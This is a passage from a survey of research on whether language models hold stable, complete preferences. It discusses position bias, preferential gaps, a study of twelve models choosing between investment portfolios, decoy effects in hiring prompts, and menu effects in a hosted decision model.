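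Some reversals probably are ties, and Dohmen and Gerasimou test for them more strictly. They asked 308 people to choose from 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, and searched for the ranking with ties that best matched all of each person's choices. A tie between two lotteries therefore also had to fit that person's choices from the other menus. About a quarter of the participants were consistent with a single ranking throughout, and roughly half of those had at least one tie between different lotteries. Similarly, a tie for GPT-4o at $3,000 must fit its choices at nearby prices.

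### A price sweep

An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the car's make, age and condition, then raising the money in small steps from $1,000 to $10,000 and recording the probability of each letter in both orders at each step.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the money relative to the car is 2 × ln(amount / $3,000) in log-odds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves of this kind to quantities of other goods. Suppose also that the option labelled "A" gets a bonus of 1. The policy then favours "A" in both orders at every amount between about $1,820 and $4,950. It favours the car in both orders at $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000, as GPT-4o did.

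For comparison, a second policy has no ranking of the car against any sum in that band and tends to choose the option labelled "A" instead. The table gives the probability that each policy chooses the money.

| Money offered | Fixed bias, money as A | Fixed bias, car as A | Gap, money as A | Gap, car as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 55% | 14% | 73% | 27% |
| $3,000 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
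| $4,000 | 83% | 40% | 73% | 27% |

Both policies favour "A" at all three prices in both orders, but the probabilities rise with the price only for the policy with a fixed bias. A policy that is exactly indifferent at $3,000 and uses position only to break ties would take the car at $2,000 and the money at $4,000 in either order.

Offering $3,000 against $3,000 would measure the bias separately. The options are identical, so any lean towards "A" is the bias. If that bias is small but the model chooses by position over a wide range of prices, a fixed bias becomes a poor explanation.

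A flat stretch in the probabilities would be good evidence of a gap, though not conclusive. A policy could have a complete ranking but also have learned to answer "A" whenever two values are fairly close, which would hide how it ranks those options. The probabilities could also look flat because the bias is so strong that every answer is nearly certain. In that case, experimenters should compare log-odds, since a move from 99.0% to 99.6% is almost as large on that scale as one from 50% to 72%.

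Another kind of test gives a reason to doubt that a model that answers by position is indifferent between the options. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, each 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time.

Won and colleagues then changed how they accessed the models. Through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, Opus favoured the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% through the programming interface and to 22% with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter on all 18 dilemmas through a client that left it little room to reason, but on only 22% with reasoning. Its choices also became more one-sided, rising from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means unanimous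 choices.

If the repeated letters had reflected settled indifference, we would expect the choices to stay nearly evenly split once the models had more room to reason. The reasoning may have created preferences that were not there before, and Won and colleagues do not claim that the later choices are the models' true values. But Opus's choices became more one-sided mostly when the software changed, before reasoning was turned on. An even split obtained through one piece of software is therefore weak evidence that a model is indifferent.

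### How common order effects are in 2026

Order effects remain common, but their size depends heavily on the model and the question. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. They varied the larger sum, the wording, the labels and the order. Most prompts also included a time horizon, the date by which the investment should pay off. Each model answered 960 prompts.

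Without a time horizon, four of the newer models chose the larger, later sum this often:

| Model | Later sum listed second | Later sum listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose the later sum. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the overall preferences of Haiku and Sonnet as an artifact of position, which may be too strong. If Sonnet's position bias is fixed, its two percentages imply a bias of about 2.2 in log-odds toward the second option and a preference of about 0.6 for the later sum. This calculation is rough because the percentages combine different wordings and amounts, but the order effect doesn't rule out a modest underlying preference.

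The results with a time horizon are harder to explain as indifference. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. At these horizons, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, gave the same answer in both orders for at most 6% of pairs and generally chose whichever option was listed first. With no horizon, it gave the same answer in both orders for 92% of pairs and nearly always took the later sum. The model apparently failed to work out which option met the deadline and chose by position instead.

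Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 had almost no effect on Qwen's choices at these horizons. This isn't good evidence of a preferential gap, although the comparison resembles a small-improvement test with a very large improvement. A payment that arrives too late is worth nothing by the deadline, however large it is, and a bias this strong could also hide a change in value.

Larger models generally did better on these questions. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all chose the $20,000 every time at horizons of one to five years. But Sonnet still chose by position when the prompt gave no horizon, and GPT-5.4's stability fell to 73% at a horizon of 50 years.

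An overall ranking can be stable even when order affects individual pairs. In the survey comparisons in *JEV versus LLMs*, for example, each text was compared with about twenty others, so a few reversals between close neighbours would hardly change its score. That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to sort hundreds of texts. But a stable ranking is little evidence of whether two neighbours are tied, slightly different or unranked, and those are the pairs that matter for completeness.

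### When a model may decline

A neutral answer has to separate ties from cases where the options are incomparable. The prompt for JEV combined the two in a single option, "equal or incomparable". Mahajan and colleagues offered "Depends" as a separate option from "Equal Preference", the only one of the two that indicates a tie. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends".

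A model's decision to decline can depend on the order of the options. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* tested this with questions about social bias, rotating the options so that each appeared in every position. On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the positions changed. The overall abstention rate barely changed because switches in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. We should therefore treat an abstention as evidence of a gap only if it persists when the order changes.

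The answer format also matters. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from a list of twelve, which ranged from writing a short poem to making a lethal virus. The list also included doing nothing and doing anything they liked. The models did not have to perform the tasks. In one condition they replied in free text, and another language model identified the choice, if there was one. In the other, the software forced them to select an option.

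When they could reply freely, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. Asked to pick between Holocaust denial and extremist indoctrination, Haiku replied that it had no hidden preference between bad options. The forced format produced a choice even for pairs like this. When the experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry scale with "do nothing" set to zero, each task was on the same side of zero in both formats, but some ratings differed in size by more than sampling error could explain. The free-text format may have changed the ratings partly by giving the models space to reason before choosing.

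A model's refusal to choose between two harmful tasks is not clear evidence of a preferential gap. If the model may decline, declining is effectively a third option, and choosing it suggests only that the model ranks it above both tasks. The model may or may not rank one task above the other. Refusals to choose between two harmless options would be more informative, since safety training gives a model less reason to avoid both.

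In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) analyse how forced answers can mislead someone trying to learn a person's preferences. They model a person with several priorities, each of which completely ranks the possibilities. A forced comparison records a winner whether those priorities conflict or the person is indifferent. If a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand strangers or the person's mother, a priority on saving lives conflicts with one on protecting family. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority gives much reason to choose, so the person is indifferent.

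Flanigan and Si prove that standard random utility models, including Bradley–Terry, are a special case in which all the priorities reduce to one difference in score and any indecision becomes noise. A learner that assumes this special case can go wrong if an undecided person chooses in some other way, such as with a consistent bias. In their simulations, such behaviour caused large errors on some measures of what the learner inferred and modest errors on others. When the person could report indecision, the learner needed fewer questions to learn the preferences accurately, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

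Their analysis concerns human choosers, but the same problem can arise when researchers fit utilities to a language model's choices. If a policy gives weight to both the usefulness of a car and the flexibility of cash, but has learned no way to trade one off against the other, it will still pick a letter when the prompt accepts only "A" or "B". Researchers who average over both orders will then record an even split, and the fitted scale will treat the car as equal in value to some sum of money.

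## Twelve models choosing between investment portfolios

Two investment portfolios are easier to compare than a car and a sum of money, partly because they have more in common. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster describe each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies around that average. They asked twelve models to choose between pairs of portfolios and tested whether the choices fit a single ranking. They concluded that a model's ranking stays fairly stable when the presentation changes, but the strength of its preferences does not.

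### The prompt and the portfolios

The expected returns ran from 2% to 18% in steps of one point, and the standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five, which gives 17 × 10 = 170 portfolios. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has 12% and 20%. The better option depends on how much risk the chooser will accept for a higher return, so there is no correct answer. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B", and the words "I choose Option" came just before its answer, so its choice was a single token.

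For seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the answer letters directly, which gives exact log-odds without sampling. They mostly estimated the probabilities for five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

Each pair also appeared in a mirrored version, with the portfolios swapped between A and B. They combined the two results as

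corrected log-odds = ½ × (log-odds of "A" in the original − log-odds of "A" in the mirror)

This is counterbalancing on the log-odds scale, which removes any constant bonus for "A".

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a simple utility to each model's choices:

value = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

log-odds of A over B = κ × (value of A − value of B)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The parameter β measures risk aversion, and the scale κ measures how steeply the log-odds change with a difference in value. One unit of value equals one percentage point of expected return.

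All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Raising the standard deviation from 10% to 20% at the same expected return therefore lowers a portfolio's value by 0.9 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Ministral.

The scale varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. In the example above, the fitted values favour option B by 3.2 points for Llama and 5.1 for Gemma 4. Both models therefore rank B first, but Llama should choose it only about 53% of the time, and Gemma 4 more than 99.9% of the time.

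### Why the random utility form is not enough

Buchanan and Foster prove that the formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities is exactly a logit random utility model. Each token's score is its utility, and the temperature sets the size of the random errors.

The proof works for any scores, even those of a model that answers "A" to every question, which would have a high utility for the letter "A". The utility belongs to a letter in a particular prompt, and a new prompt produces new scores. Buchanan and Foster point out that scores within one prompt can never form a cycle, so the question is whether the rankings from separate prompts fit one ordering of the portfolios.

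According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit is the only random utility model that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but a language model may violate this property when a new option changes the prompt.

Buchanan and Foster also report a "completeness" score, which is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters. Most of the models scored close to 1, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. The score has little to do with complete preferences, since a model with a preferential gap between two portfolios could score 1.000 by picking a letter at random.

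### Identical, dominated and added options

Four tests bear more directly on the models' preferences:

- Identical options: A and B are the same portfolio. The score is 1 if both letters are equally likely and 0 if the model always picks the same one.
- Dominance: one portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk. The model passes if it is more likely to choose that one.
- Transitivity: a model that favours x over y and y over z should favour x over z. The score is the share of such chains in which it does, so settling the last comparison by a coin flip would score 0.5.
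- Added option: the menu gains a third portfolio, c, which is worse than both a and b. The odds between a and b should stay the same.

For the added option, the score is

D = ln( P(a) / P(b) ) without c − ln( P(a) / P(b) ) with c

score = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

If the odds do not change, D is 0 and the score is 1. If even odds become three to one, the score is 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. Portfolio c is not a decoy because it is worse than both other portfolios.

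Every model passed every dominance test. The other scores differed widely, as these five models show:

| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet picked the same letter almost every time when the portfolios were identical, but none of its chains ended in a cycle. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score of the twelve, with a cycle in one chain out of seven. Some of Haiku's cycles may be noise, since Buchanan and Foster estimated its probabilities from about 25 answers per comparison.

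A lean towards one letter is harmless when the portfolios are identical, because either answer leads to the same outcome. The test is still a useful measure of position bias, as offering GPT-4o $3,000 against $3,000 would be. But the results suggest that the measured bias may not carry over to other choices. Gemma 4's score implies an average lean of more than 10 in log-odds towards the second option, while its lean averaged only about 0.6 across the pairs that Buchanan and Foster used to fit its utility.

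A fixed bonus would be the same size in both cases. Gemma 4 may instead have learned a habit for exact ties. Mazeika and colleagues suggested a similar habit for GPT-4o, but thought it covered close choices too. A fixed bonus also doesn't easily explain the results for Qwen 3 8B, which leaned towards the first option by 0.3 in one sample of pairs and towards the second by about 1.0 in others, so its bias depends on the portfolios.

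Position still mattered when portfolios were close but not equal in value. Among the seven open-weight models, the same letter won in both orders for 42% of the pairs that Buchanan and Foster designed to be equal in value. The share fell to 14% when one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and to zero when one dominated the other.

### Does the added-option score measure steepness?

The score for the added option depends partly on the scale κ, so the same disturbance can make one model look very unstable and another almost perfectly stable. Suppose the third portfolio changes the relative value of the other two by 2 points of return. Gemma 4's log-odds would move by about 3, for a score of 0.10, while Llama 3.1 8B's would move by about 0.08, for a score of 0.96.

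We can roughly undo this by converting the score back to the change in log-odds, ln(2 / score − 1), and dividing by the scale. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| Model | Added-option score | Scale κ | Shift in log-odds | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.249 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 0.632 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
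| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 1.482 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

Gemma 4 has the worst score of the twelve models, but its relative values shifted less than half as much as Llama's. Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 14B have almost the same score, but Gemma 2's relative values shifted two and a half times as much. These shifts are approximate because they are converted from published scores, each of which is an average over many menus.

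Ranking the seven open-weight models from steepest to flattest also ranks them from worst to best on the added option, except for one neighbouring pair. The proprietary models do not follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has a steep scale of 1.044 and still scores 0.802.

Buchanan and Foster also trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in their target scale. The score fell from 0.95 at a scale of 1 to 0.50 at a scale of 4. If the added option had shifted the relative values by the same amount in both versions, the score would have fallen only to about 0.80. Steepness therefore explains part of the drop, but the added option also shifted the steeper model's values more.

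Models that score low on the identical-options test also tend to score low on the added-option test. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both problems. That may be right, but both scores also fall as a model's log-odds become steeper, so they could be correlated even without a common cause. A policy that ignored the portfolios and flipped a fair coin would score 1.000 on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B scores well partly because it is fairly close to that policy.

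### How stable is the ranking?

The added-option score measures a change in odds, which may or may not reverse a choice. The score is 0.13 both when the log-odds of a over b fall from 5.0 to 2.3, which leaves a as the favourite, and when they fall from 1.0 to −1.7, which makes b the favourite. To judge whether the ordering is stable, we would want to know how often the favourite changes.

Buchanan and Foster argue that such changes can be observed only when a model is nearly indifferent. Their data make this plausible for the open-weight models. In the comparisons used to test transitivity, the corrected log-odds averaged 6.1 in size when one portfolio dominated, 4.2 when return traded off against risk, and 1.8 when the two portfolios were designed to be equal in value. A shift of 1 or 2 would reverse choices mostly in the last group.

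The high transitivity scores also support a stable ranking, although the test was fairly easy. One portfolio dominated the other in a third of the comparisons, and the models never got those wrong. The scores describe choices after the correction for position, but someone who asks a question in only one order gets an uncorrected answer. Those answers could form cycles that the correction removes.

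The fitted utility explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected log-odds. But Buchanan and Foster selected pairs with widely differing returns and risks to estimate β precisely. When they drew pairs at random, the same formula explained between 48% and 71%. The simple formula therefore leaves out a good deal of how the models choose. A more flexible utility might fit better, so the weaker fit is not evidence that the models lack an ordering.

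Rewording the prompt is a more serious problem for the claim of a stable ranking because it can change a model's risk aversion (β), which, unlike the scale, affects which portfolio ranks higher. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings with the same portfolios. Gemma 4's β hardly changed, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when the prompt listed the options in a compact format.

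One portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. Under the original wording, Llama's fitted values are 5.4 for the safer portfolio and 2.5 for the riskier one. Under the compact wording they are 8.0 and 11.8, so the ranking reverses. Ministral 3 8B's fitted ranking of this pair also reverses.

Llama's choices under each wording contained almost no cycles, as we would expect if each wording selects its own ordering. The reversal is small in practice because Llama's scale is low. Its predicted chance of choosing the riskier portfolio rises only from 47% to 52%. Even so, Buchanan and Foster's conclusion fits Gemma 4 better than Llama, the opposite of what the added-option scores suggest.

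None of these tests shows whether the models have preferential gaps between some close pairs of portfolios. The open-weight models would suit a small-improvement test, because experimenters could raise one return by a point and read the exact change in log-odds without collecting thousands of answers.

### Reasoning and other kinds of choice

The main experiment records each model's immediate answer, before any written reasoning. Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the smaller open-weight models to explain their reasoning first, and position bias grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. The scale also rose, but not enough to offset the larger bias.

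Models trained to reason behave differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between simple gambles. The order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but strongly influenced the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and attribute the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Asking an ordinary model to explain itself apparently does not have the same effect.

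A model can also give stable answers by calculating them. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens (points in a game) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Swapping the options did not change the point at which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched from the gamble to the sure payment, but it moved that point by nearly one token for Claude Opus 5.

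Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the gamble's expected value, here 10 tokens, and compare it with the sure payment. That result doesn't depend on the order, so the stability may be weak evidence of any underlying attitude to risk. GPT-5.6 Sol did not always choose by expected value. It was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a sure sum about 8% lower. Choosing between portfolios also requires a view on how much return justifies a given risk, so answers that are stable for simple gambles may not be stable for portfolios.

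Evidence from other domains is mixed. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone, assess patients and invest money. Five of them ranked in the same order of caution on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious on the other two tasks. The models did not rank consistently in how steeply their decisions responded to perceived danger.

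This resembles Buchanan and Foster's contrast between a stable ranking and an unstable strength, but Sun and colleagues ranked models against one another. A model could remain the most cautious of the five while reversing many of its choices between outcomes.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which a model divides a sum between itself and someone else. Most models favoured equal splits, but they moved towards maximizing their own payoff when the prompt masked the social context. However, if the new wording hides that another person receives the rest, the model may be choosing between different outcomes.

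## Adding a third option to the menu

The third portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test was worse than both the others. Psychologists who study menu effects in people usually add a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than only one of the original options. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that is clearly better than it. Researchers call this the attraction effect, and some have since found it in language models.

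### How a decoy works

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) uses the example of hiring a nurse. The job requires experience in clinical decision-making and patient care, which count equally.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

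The decoy has less experience than the target in both areas. It has less than the competitor in clinical decision-making but more in patient care. A recruiter has no reason to hire the decoy, so adding it should not affect the choice between the other two. If adding it makes the recruiter more likely to hire the target, the choices violate regularity, and random error alone can't explain them.

A recruiter could show the effect without changing any opinion about the candidates' skills. Theoretical work by Basu Mallik and colleagues includes an example with the same structure as the three nurses, in which a chooser combines each option's rank on two attributes. Suppose the recruiter adds each candidate's ranks in clinical decision-making and patient care, multiplying the first by 1.2, and hires whoever has the lowest total. With two candidates, the target scores 2 × 1.2 + 1 = 3.4 and the competitor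 scores 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, so the competitor gets the job. Adding the decoy, who ranks second in patient care, moves the competitor down to third on that attribute. The competitor now scores 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 and the target still scores 3.4, so the target gets the job.

This recruiter always ranks the candidates the same way on each skill, but has no context-free preference between the target and the competitor. An attraction effect in a language model could similarly arise because the model has stable views about attributes but combines them differently depending on the menu.

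### Decoys in older language models

Early evidence came from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, makes the model's choices more like people's. The researchers wrote questions about frying pans, phones, cars and properties, giving each option a price and usually a quality rating. Some questions offered two options and others added a decoy, with the options in every possible order.

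Their score is the target's share of answers when the decoy is present minus its share when the decoy is absent. A score of 0.20 means the decoy raised the target's share by 20 percentage points. They calculated separate scores for targets that cost more than the competitor and targets that cost less.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | More expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | No | 0.02 | −0.15 |
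| Flan-T5 | Yes | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so its scores come from prompts that began with an example of a question and answer.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces or strengthens such biases. Their decoy results are more mixed, because Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct each show a clear attraction effect for only one kind of target. Flan-T5 picked the more expensive option nearly every time without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly raise its score for that target. The score fell because the model sometimes switched to the decoy, which cost even more.

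DaVinci's negative scores have a simpler cause, which is that the model picked the last option almost every time. Over all orders, the target comes last in half of the two-option lists and a third of the three-option lists, so always picking the last option produces a score of 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17. DaVinci-003, a later version trained on instructions and human feedback, scored −0.02 and 0.08, but some of that increase may have occurred only because it stopped answering by position.

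Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment is stronger evidence of an attraction effect. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter for six jobs, from welder to social psychologist, and listed the three candidates in all six possible orders. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampled GPT-4 100 times per order. The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. With GPT-4, the effect appeared for mechanical engineer only after they gave the decoy the same degree as the target.

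The effect was larger on average in GPT-4 and varied more between jobs. In one extreme case, with a particular listing order for the nursing job, adding the decoy raised GPT-4's probability of choosing the target from close to zero to almost one. Both models' choices also depended heavily on the listing order.

Averaging over every order does not fully remove a position bonus when the number of options changes. However, Valkanova and Yordanov tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. Decoys worse than only the target tended to help the target, decoys worse than only the competitor helped the competitor, and decoys worse than both made little difference. A position bonus can't explain this pattern because the bonus does not depend on which candidate is better than the decoy.

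The menu is also unlikely to have given the models useful information. The prompt stated each candidate's qualifications, so adding a weak applicant revealed nothing about the strong ones. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the prompt used pronouns of the same gender for both, though gender had no bearing on the job. A long warning that explained the decoy effect and advised the model to ignore dominated candidates did not significantly reduce the average bias in either model.

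### Decoys and newer models

Much less evidence exists about decoys in current models. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models and found attraction effects along with three others documented in people. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, an option gains when the new one makes it the middle choice. In the repulsion effect, the opposite of attraction, a decoy lowers the share of the option that beats it. The models also showed context effects when they offered suggestions or listed pros and cons instead of choosing.

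The decoy effect may extend to agents that use websites on a person's behalf. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kevin Bösch, one of its co-authors, that found the effect in agents that control a computer. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, which did not include decoys, 3,600 agents running on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shopped in a simulated grocery store where some products were preselected or came with a social cue.

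Without reasoning, preselecting a product multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 12, and the social cue multiplied them by about 28. With high reasoning, the effect of preselection fell to about 6 and that of the social cue rose to about 50. The agents may have become better at ignoring cues that carry no information about the product, as preselection does not, whereas a social cue may be evidence that the product is good. Preselection still had an effect with high reasoning, so it is plausible that current shopping agents also respond to decoys, but these results do not test that.

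*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) already assumes that AI shoppers show the decoy effect, and it models sellers who exploit this and other biases. Its evidence for the effect is the 2023 results of Itzhak and colleagues, which varied widely between models and come from models that are now several generations old.

### A pre-registered test of Jev

The most careful recent test of added options used Jev, which also judged the political texts discussed earlier. A user sends Jev a text, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. According to *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), its developer, TypeSafe, describes training it by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, meaning that options given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. TypeSafe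 has not published Jev's full design.

For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) sent Jev 299,463 requests in October 2026. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before measuring anything. Most of the questions gave Jev a customer's message from one of two collections, BANKING77 and CLINC150, and asked it to identify what the customer wanted. For example, a message about when a new card will arrive has one correct label among dozens of banking topics.

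For each message, they offered Jev the correct label and the wrong label it had found most plausible. They measured the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one before and after adding a third label, averaging over both orders of the original two. In the main results, the third label came last. They measured shifts only on messages where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%, about a quarter of the total.

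Jev's answers vary even when the request stays the same. When the researchers repeated one kind of question three times, the three results were not all equal for 39.5% of messages. Random variation can make it look as if the new label changed the odds, so Rajput and colleagues ran each menu twice and computed

squared excess = ΔL² − ½ × (n₂² + n₃²)

ΔL is the change in log-odds when the third label is added to the menu. The two runs differ by n₂ for the two-option menu and by n₃ for the three-option menu.

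This works if each measurement is a true value plus independent noise. The average of ΔL² is then the square of the true shift plus the noise variances of both menus. Each repeat difference compares two noisy measurements of the same menu, so its square averages twice that menu's noise variance. Half the sum of the two squares therefore equals the total noise variance on average, and subtracting it from ΔL² leaves, on average, the square of the true shift. Without this correction, a true shift of 0.20 with combined noise of 0.16 would produce changes with a typical size of √(0.20² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.26.

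The typical size of the systematic shift is the square root of the average squared excess over many messages. Shifts in opposite directions do not cancel in this measure, so the table also gives the average shift to show the net direction. A positive average means a shift towards the right answer.

| Added label | Typical shift, BANKING77 | Typical shift, CLINC150 | Average shift | Top choice changed, BANKING77 |
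|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated field | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

The systematic shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a 70% probability down to about 63% or up to about 76%. The last column covers all the BANKING77 messages, including those with an easy answer, and counts a change in either of two listing orders. Repeating the same request changed the top choice about 1% of the time.

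The results for unrelated labels are the hardest to explain with random error. These labels received at most 0.1% of the probability, so they took almost none from the original two. If adding one still changes the favourite, the new favourite's probability must have risen, unless the original two were almost level. Rajput and colleagues leave a formal test of regularity for later work, but their results suggest that Jev violates it on some messages.

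Adding a label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the right answer by 0.10 on average. This is a similarity effect, since the new label drew probability from the one it resembled. Rajput and colleagues say this rules out attraction, which would have helped the wrong answer. That is true of these labels, but they were not decoys like the third nurse, because the researchers chose them for similar wording and not because the wrong answer beat them on every attribute. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the hiring study, and Rajput and colleagues list proper decoys among the tests still to run.

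### Duplicates and Luce's rule

Under Luce's rule, each option's probability is its share of the total weight, which has an odd consequence for duplicates. Before the paraphrase, Jev gave the right answer a probability of 0.656 and the wrong answer 0.344, on average. If we add an exact copy of the wrong answer with the same weight, Luce's rule predicts that the right answer will fall to

0.656 / (0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344) = 0.488

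The right answer loses a quarter of its probability because a wrong one appears twice.

In elimination by aspects, Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of human choice, the chooser picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats this until one option remains. A duplicate has the same features as the original, so no feature can eliminate one and keep the other. The theory predicts instead that the right answer keeps its 0.656 and the two copies split the remaining 0.344.

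| | Before | Luce's rule | Elimination by aspects | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| Wrong answer | 0.344 | 0.256 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| Paraphrase | – | 0.256 | 0.172 | 0.124 |

The right answer kept almost all of its probability, much as Tversky's theory predicts. But the paraphrase received about a third of the wrong answers' combined share rather than half, so Jev apparently treated the two wordings as partial substitutes. A paraphrase can also fit the message better or worse than the original wording, and Jev rated the paraphrase higher in 25% of cases.

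Breaking Luce's rule in this way is sensible, as it was for the commuter with two identical buses. A violation in the duplicate test is therefore evidence against the logit model but not against a stable ranking.

### Scoring options together or separately

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two smaller models. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then scales the scores to add up to one. An added label shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03, and an added paraphrase lowered the right answer's probability about as much as Luce's rule predicts. Qwen3.5-4B-Base read all the options in one prompt, and its log-odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. It was barely better than chance at these questions, so its poor ability at the task may have contributed to the shift.

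This comparison suggests that menu effects depend on how a system processes its options. Kev-4B has almost none because it scores each option without comparing it to the others. Jev's design is secret, but its results are what we would expect if each option's score depended on the rest of the list. By contrast, adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same request changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.001.

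Asking a separate yes/no question about each label removed Jev's menu effect. Adding labels then shifted the log-odds between the "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with the list.

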